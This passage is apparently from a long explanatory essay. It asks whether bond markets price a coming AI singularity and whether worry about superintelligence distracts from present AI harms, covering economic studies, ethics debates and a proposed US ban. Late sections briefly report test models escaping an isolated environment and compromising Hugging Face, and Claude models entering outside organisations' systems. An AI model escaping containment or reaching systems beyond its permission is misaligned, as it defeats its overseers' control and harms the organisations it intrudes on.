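| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

The table is consistent with a modest chance of transformative AI, because other forces could easily hide a half-point rise in real rates. A rise of 13 points would be obvious, and real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors were firmly rejecting the shortest timelines. The picture had changed little by late 2025, when CBO put the yield on ten-year government bonds at 4.1%, or roughly 2% after inflation.

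Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. The 2023 paper also finds the link in surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Evidence that people save less when they expect to die is more limited and comes from the behavior of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. But nobody has observed a bond market whose traders expect human extinction.

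Someone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written about betting against 30-year government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. This bet pays nothing if a sudden catastrophe arrives before rates rise. Borrowing avoids that problem. A planner who borrowed another $100 million for 30 years at 1.6% would owe $161 million at the end, but only about $65 million in expectation if there is a 60% chance that a singularity will make the debt irrelevant. The loan would be a cheap way to pay for safety work now if the 60% estimate is right and the planner can find a lender who disagrees with it.

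### Why yields might stay low anyway

The equation assumes that everyone shares in the growth and knows that it is coming. Suppose a worker is equally likely to become 30% richer or 20% poorer next year. Average growth is 5%, which would imply a real rate of about 6% if it were certain. But the worker saves to guard against the bad outcome, and with ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate is almost exactly zero. Expecting AI to transform the economy could therefore lower interest rates if most people feared losing their jobs to it.

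Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built this possibility into a full model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the main version, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues had expected inequality to matter less, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and would want to save less as they grew richer. Maresca's result shows that the opposite is at least possible.

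Another objection, from a reply in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if AI brought new goods that people would badly want to afford. For example, someone who expected a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2040 would have a strong reason to save for it. But new goods wouldn't stop rates from rising if investors expected extinction.

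The most direct test of what investors believe is how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simple theory, impressive models should push yields up, but long-term yields fell, in some cases by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was larger than chance would easily explain, but over 30 days on either side, the evidence was weaker.

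They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. After 17 of the releases, its users expected general AI sooner than before, and after the other 13 they expected it later. Yields fell clearly only around the first group. So investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

If everyone shares equally in the economy's ups and downs, the simplest explanation is that each release lowered the growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, nearly all of the growth that CBO projects, which is hard to believe. Each release might also have made investors think an extreme outcome less likely, but that can't be the whole explanation either. Human extinction or an end to scarcity would make ordinary bonds and inflation-linked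 bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome shouldn't change the ratio of their prices. For long-term bonds, that ratio did change.

Other economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI could lower yields. It might make the owners of AI companies richer, and they would save much of the gain. It might also raise expected tax revenue, which would make government debt safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of models that only their makers can run, but rose around the release of models that anyone can download. That would fit Maresca's account if investors expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

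Share prices and investment suggest more optimism than bonds do. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms see a real chance of a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Such a boom would be large but far short of a singularity. High share prices are even harder to interpret because, as *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) points out, people who fear losing their income to AI may buy AI shares as insurance. They would pay more than the expected profits justify, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back in claims.

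## Does attention to a singularity come at the expense of present problems?

With a fixed budget, money spent on a singularity comes at the expense of present problems. If the planner spends $100 million on it instead of on bed nets, about 20,000 people die whom the nets would have saved. Critics make the broader claim that talk of a singularity also takes public concern, researchers' time and lawmakers' patience away from poverty, climate change and the harm AI already does. This is harder to settle, because someone who starts to worry about superintelligence doesn't have to stop worrying about malaria.

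### From "if" to "then"

The best-known version of the charge is in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a philosopher of science's paper on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Nordmann described how a single sentence can lead people to stop asking whether a technology will ever exist. The first half raises a possibility, such as machines that read thoughts, and the second half names a consequence that calls for attention now, such as the loss of privacy.

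Hypotheticals about the future are sometimes turned into moral duties in the present. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder. Nordmann objected when this became the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. He considered ethical concern a scarce resource, which ethicists squander on incredible futures. For example, debates about mind-reading machines drew attention away from deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' movements and moods.

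He contrasted this with global warming. When people heard that the Netherlands might end up under water, they asked two questions about the present, whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, instead of debating the ethics of underwater life.

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that ethicists who avoided speculation would leave scientists without guidance and would have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought ethicists should choose work by how much good it could do, and so should weigh a possible future by its probability and its importance. Even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

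Roache is right about the principle, which also explains the mistake Nordmann describes. The planner's formula, p × δ × V, includes Nordmann's "if" as p, the probability that a singularity happens. Leaving out p treats the singularity as certain. If p is 10%, this makes the case for preparation look ten times as strong as it is.

Nordmann was less fair to Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann took Bostrom to be arguing that because the outcome is uncertain, the odds are equal. He compared this to demanding that schools teach creationism because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which requires much less than equal odds.

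Nordmann also offered a test that now works against his conclusion, at least for AI. He thought people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether it supports research that is already funded. In 2026 the largest AI companies are openly working towards AI that improves itself. One of his examples of a remote "if" was machines acting so independently that criminal law would have to hold them responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The incident raises ethical questions about AI that already exists.

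Later writers have looked for a middle way. Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about new technology, but classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* argues for matching the ethical method to the maturity of the technology. Both proposals would suit a singularity, since some of the technology behind it is already in use and some is still hypothetical.

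Another objection is that the danger is not urgent. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. But a danger that is years away can still be urgent if the safeguards take years to build.

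### Who gains from the idea?

Other critics ask who is promoting the singularity and what they gain from it. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) objected to enthusiasts who said that they alone could make the event "friendly". He saw this as the old hope that a few very clever people could solve everything if voters and regulators kept out of the way. He thought it also tempted people to neglect poverty, disease and war by assuming that a superintelligence would soon fix them. Treder still thought that some discontinuity driven by intelligence was probable before 2100 and that people should try to influence it.

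Readers complained that he had taken his definition of the movement from something Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and later disowned. They also pointed out that he blamed the same people both for assuming a singularity must be good and for thinking careful management could make it good. Another reader answered that far more people had learned of the idea from Kurzweil's books than from Yudkowsky's circle, so the popular version deserved criticism even if the specialists no longer held it.

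The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024, coining the name TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises their thesis that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that companies use the language of safety to present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while releasing unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm.

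Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that these people share premises but not an ideology. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths. Both believe AI will shape the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry most about AI, and people who don't expect it worry more about climate change.

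This is mostly convincing, but one of Gebru and Torres's arguments doesn't depend on history or the builders' ideology. They say that engineers can't design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't be used for. Someone who fears superintelligence has as much reason to take that argument seriously as someone who fears biased software.

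The last version of the charge is about money. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it gets priority over everything else by default. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve climate change and that AI has the best chance of solving it.

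Schmidt's argument has the same form as the argument for priority and depends on the same numbers. If a data centre's emissions do $1 billion of damage and climate change will cost $10 trillion, the data centre pays for itself if it raises the chance of a complete solution by 1 in 10,000. That could be true, but someone has to show that this particular data centre makes such a difference, because without an estimate the promise of a solution could be used to excuse any amount of pollution.

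The editorial's prediction about regulation has held up less well. By 2026, fear of superintelligence had led to a bill in Congress that would dissolve companies for building it. AI Now could answer that the bill hasn't passed, and that firms may prefer arguing about future machines to accepting rules for the products they sell now.

### The comparison with religion

In 1998 the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long line of hopes that people would rise to a higher state. For most of history they had expected to do so through prayer, good behaviour or mental discipline, and more recently through Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Brin noticed that such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which is not always kind to "bright philosophers, or nerds". Yet he thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply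 too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save humanity. This is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

Treder compared the enthusiasts with Christian millenarians, who expect a thousand-year reign of Christ. Gebru and Torres also see religious prophecy in the movements they describe, which expect AGI to bring paradise if its makers get it right and doom if they don't. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in doing so.

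The resemblance to religious prophecy is real, but it is better evidence of why people like the idea than of whether it is correct. Although many prophets have predicted the end of the world, nuclear weapons can still kill most of humanity. The comparison is most useful as a warning about behaviour. Treder feared that people who expect deliverance may stop repairing what they have, and Sandberg feared that they may stop asking questions. The writer Damien Broderick thought it a pity that forecasts of a singularity fell so close to the dates favoured by the superstitious. He also saw a danger that people who put off thinking about the event because it sounds silly may lose their chance to influence it.

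### When motives matter

A speaker's motives matter when you have to take their word for something. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and a chief executive announces that it will. An honest, well-informed person with nothing to gain might say this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so your estimate should rise to 53%. An executive who needs investors might say it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so your estimate should rise only to 22%. The executive's interest makes the announcement very weak evidence, but it isn't a reason to go below 20%.

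Readers can check the steps of a published argument for themselves. Thorstad criticises the case for AI risk in this way, listing several claims that a critic could attack, such as that dangerously capable systems will be feasible by 2070 or that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. None of these objections depends on who funds the research.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied directly to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*, where he says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above C ÷ L. The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 killed seven people. With 8 billion lives at stake, the threshold for a precaution of the same cost is about a billion times lower.

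Price uses *Challenger* to show how organisations mishandle warnings. Engineers at the booster rocket supplier argued for hours that launching in freezing weather was too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled", and the supplier's managers overruled the engineers. Price concludes that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the motives of people who give warnings unless those attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. He thinks *Nature* accused scientists of sleight of hand without anything like the expertise needed to show they were wrong.

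Price's rule takes the cost of a response, C, into account, so it sets a low bar for listening and a higher one for expensive responses. A hearing on superintelligence might cost a few thousand dollars, whereas a long pause in AI research would cost far more. Critics who consider the singularity a distraction can therefore accept the rule and still oppose particular ways of spending money on superintelligence.

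### Do worries compete?

The distraction charge implies that people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms, which researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

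Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large by chance alone, adjusted for the number of tests.

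| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | under 1% |
| 2 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 5.1% |
| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 37% |
| 3 | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 22% |
| 3 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 67% |
| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 71% |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the critics. It did not recur in Study 3, a larger study in which each participant was asked about every harm instead of one chosen at random. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. There is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present problems, but less evidence about the effect of years of such headlines.

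Ratings of concern also can't show how spending will change. Suppose people rate their concern about immediate harms at 7 and about extinction at 4, and a government divides $100 million in the same proportions. Immediate harms get $63.6 million. If concern about extinction then rises to 5 and nothing else changes, immediate harms get $58.3 million, although nobody has become less worried about them. They would lose nothing if the government also raised the total to $109 million. Whether the two concerns compete for money therefore depends on whether the budget grows with them, which opinion surveys can't determine. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as showing that the distraction charge is untrue, which is more than they can show.

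Present harms may draw more public attention than the prospect of a singularity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public involvement. People avoid thinking about death, and they find it hard to picture exponential growth or to see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Someone who wants voters to care about superintelligence might do best to talk about jobs.

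### Organisations and legislatures

Some organisations have moved resources towards AGI. In April 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It kept its existing advice on other problems available, but its staff had less time for new work on them. How much the world lost depends on whether other advisers took up those causes and on what the people who changed careers would have done otherwise.

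Large funders have tended to spread their money across causes. Brennan notes that Open Philanthropy supported both charities for people alive today and work on the long-term future, and compares this to picking as many apples as possible by taking the easy ones from many trees, even if one tree has far more fruit than the others. Because each cause has diminishing returns, the planner might likewise split the $100 million.

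In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and up to 20 years in prison for violations. The ban would cover any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That standard is much lower than far surpassing the best humans at nearly everything, so a law inspired by a future danger could restrict products that people already use.

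But Sanders's office also justified the bill by present problems, according to MeriTalk. It cited recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including three in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance in a Republican Congress.

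The midterm campaign that followed showed no sign that superintelligence had crowded out everyday concerns. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. This suggests that politicians who need votes have a strong reason to talk about present problems. It doesn't refute the distraction charge, though, because nobody knows what the candidates would have talked about if superintelligence had never come up.

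### Where the concerns meet and where they compete

Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's present harms could also help prevent extreme ones. Independent inspectors who check chatbots for harm to children could also check models for hidden dangerous abilities, although they would need different tests. Better security would protect hospitals from today's hackers and make it harder for a future system to escape. Gebru and Torres's advice to build systems with a defined purpose would help too, since a program that only reads X-rays is easier to test and can't start an intelligence explosion.

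Such overlap can change the planner's decision. Suppose $100 million spent on computer security would save 12,000 lives by preventing attacks on hospitals, and would also lower the risk of catastrophe in a singularity by 1 in 100,000. With a 10% chance of a singularity and 8 billion lives at stake, the second benefit would save an expected 8,000 lives. Neither benefit alone matches the 20,000 lives that bed nets would save, but together they do. A planner who classed the project as either "present" or "future" and counted only that benefit would reject it.

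Overlap doesn't justify funding a project that does both jobs badly, though, and some conflicts remain. A researcher who spends a year looking for hidden goals in AI models can't spend it on biased hiring software. A pause in AI development might protect workers' jobs and give safety researchers more time, but patients would wait longer for any drugs the delayed models would have helped find. A new agency that inspects the most advanced models would need many of the same engineers that regulators want to work on scams, deepfakes and children's chatbots. Congress could pay for more engineers, but training them takes years.
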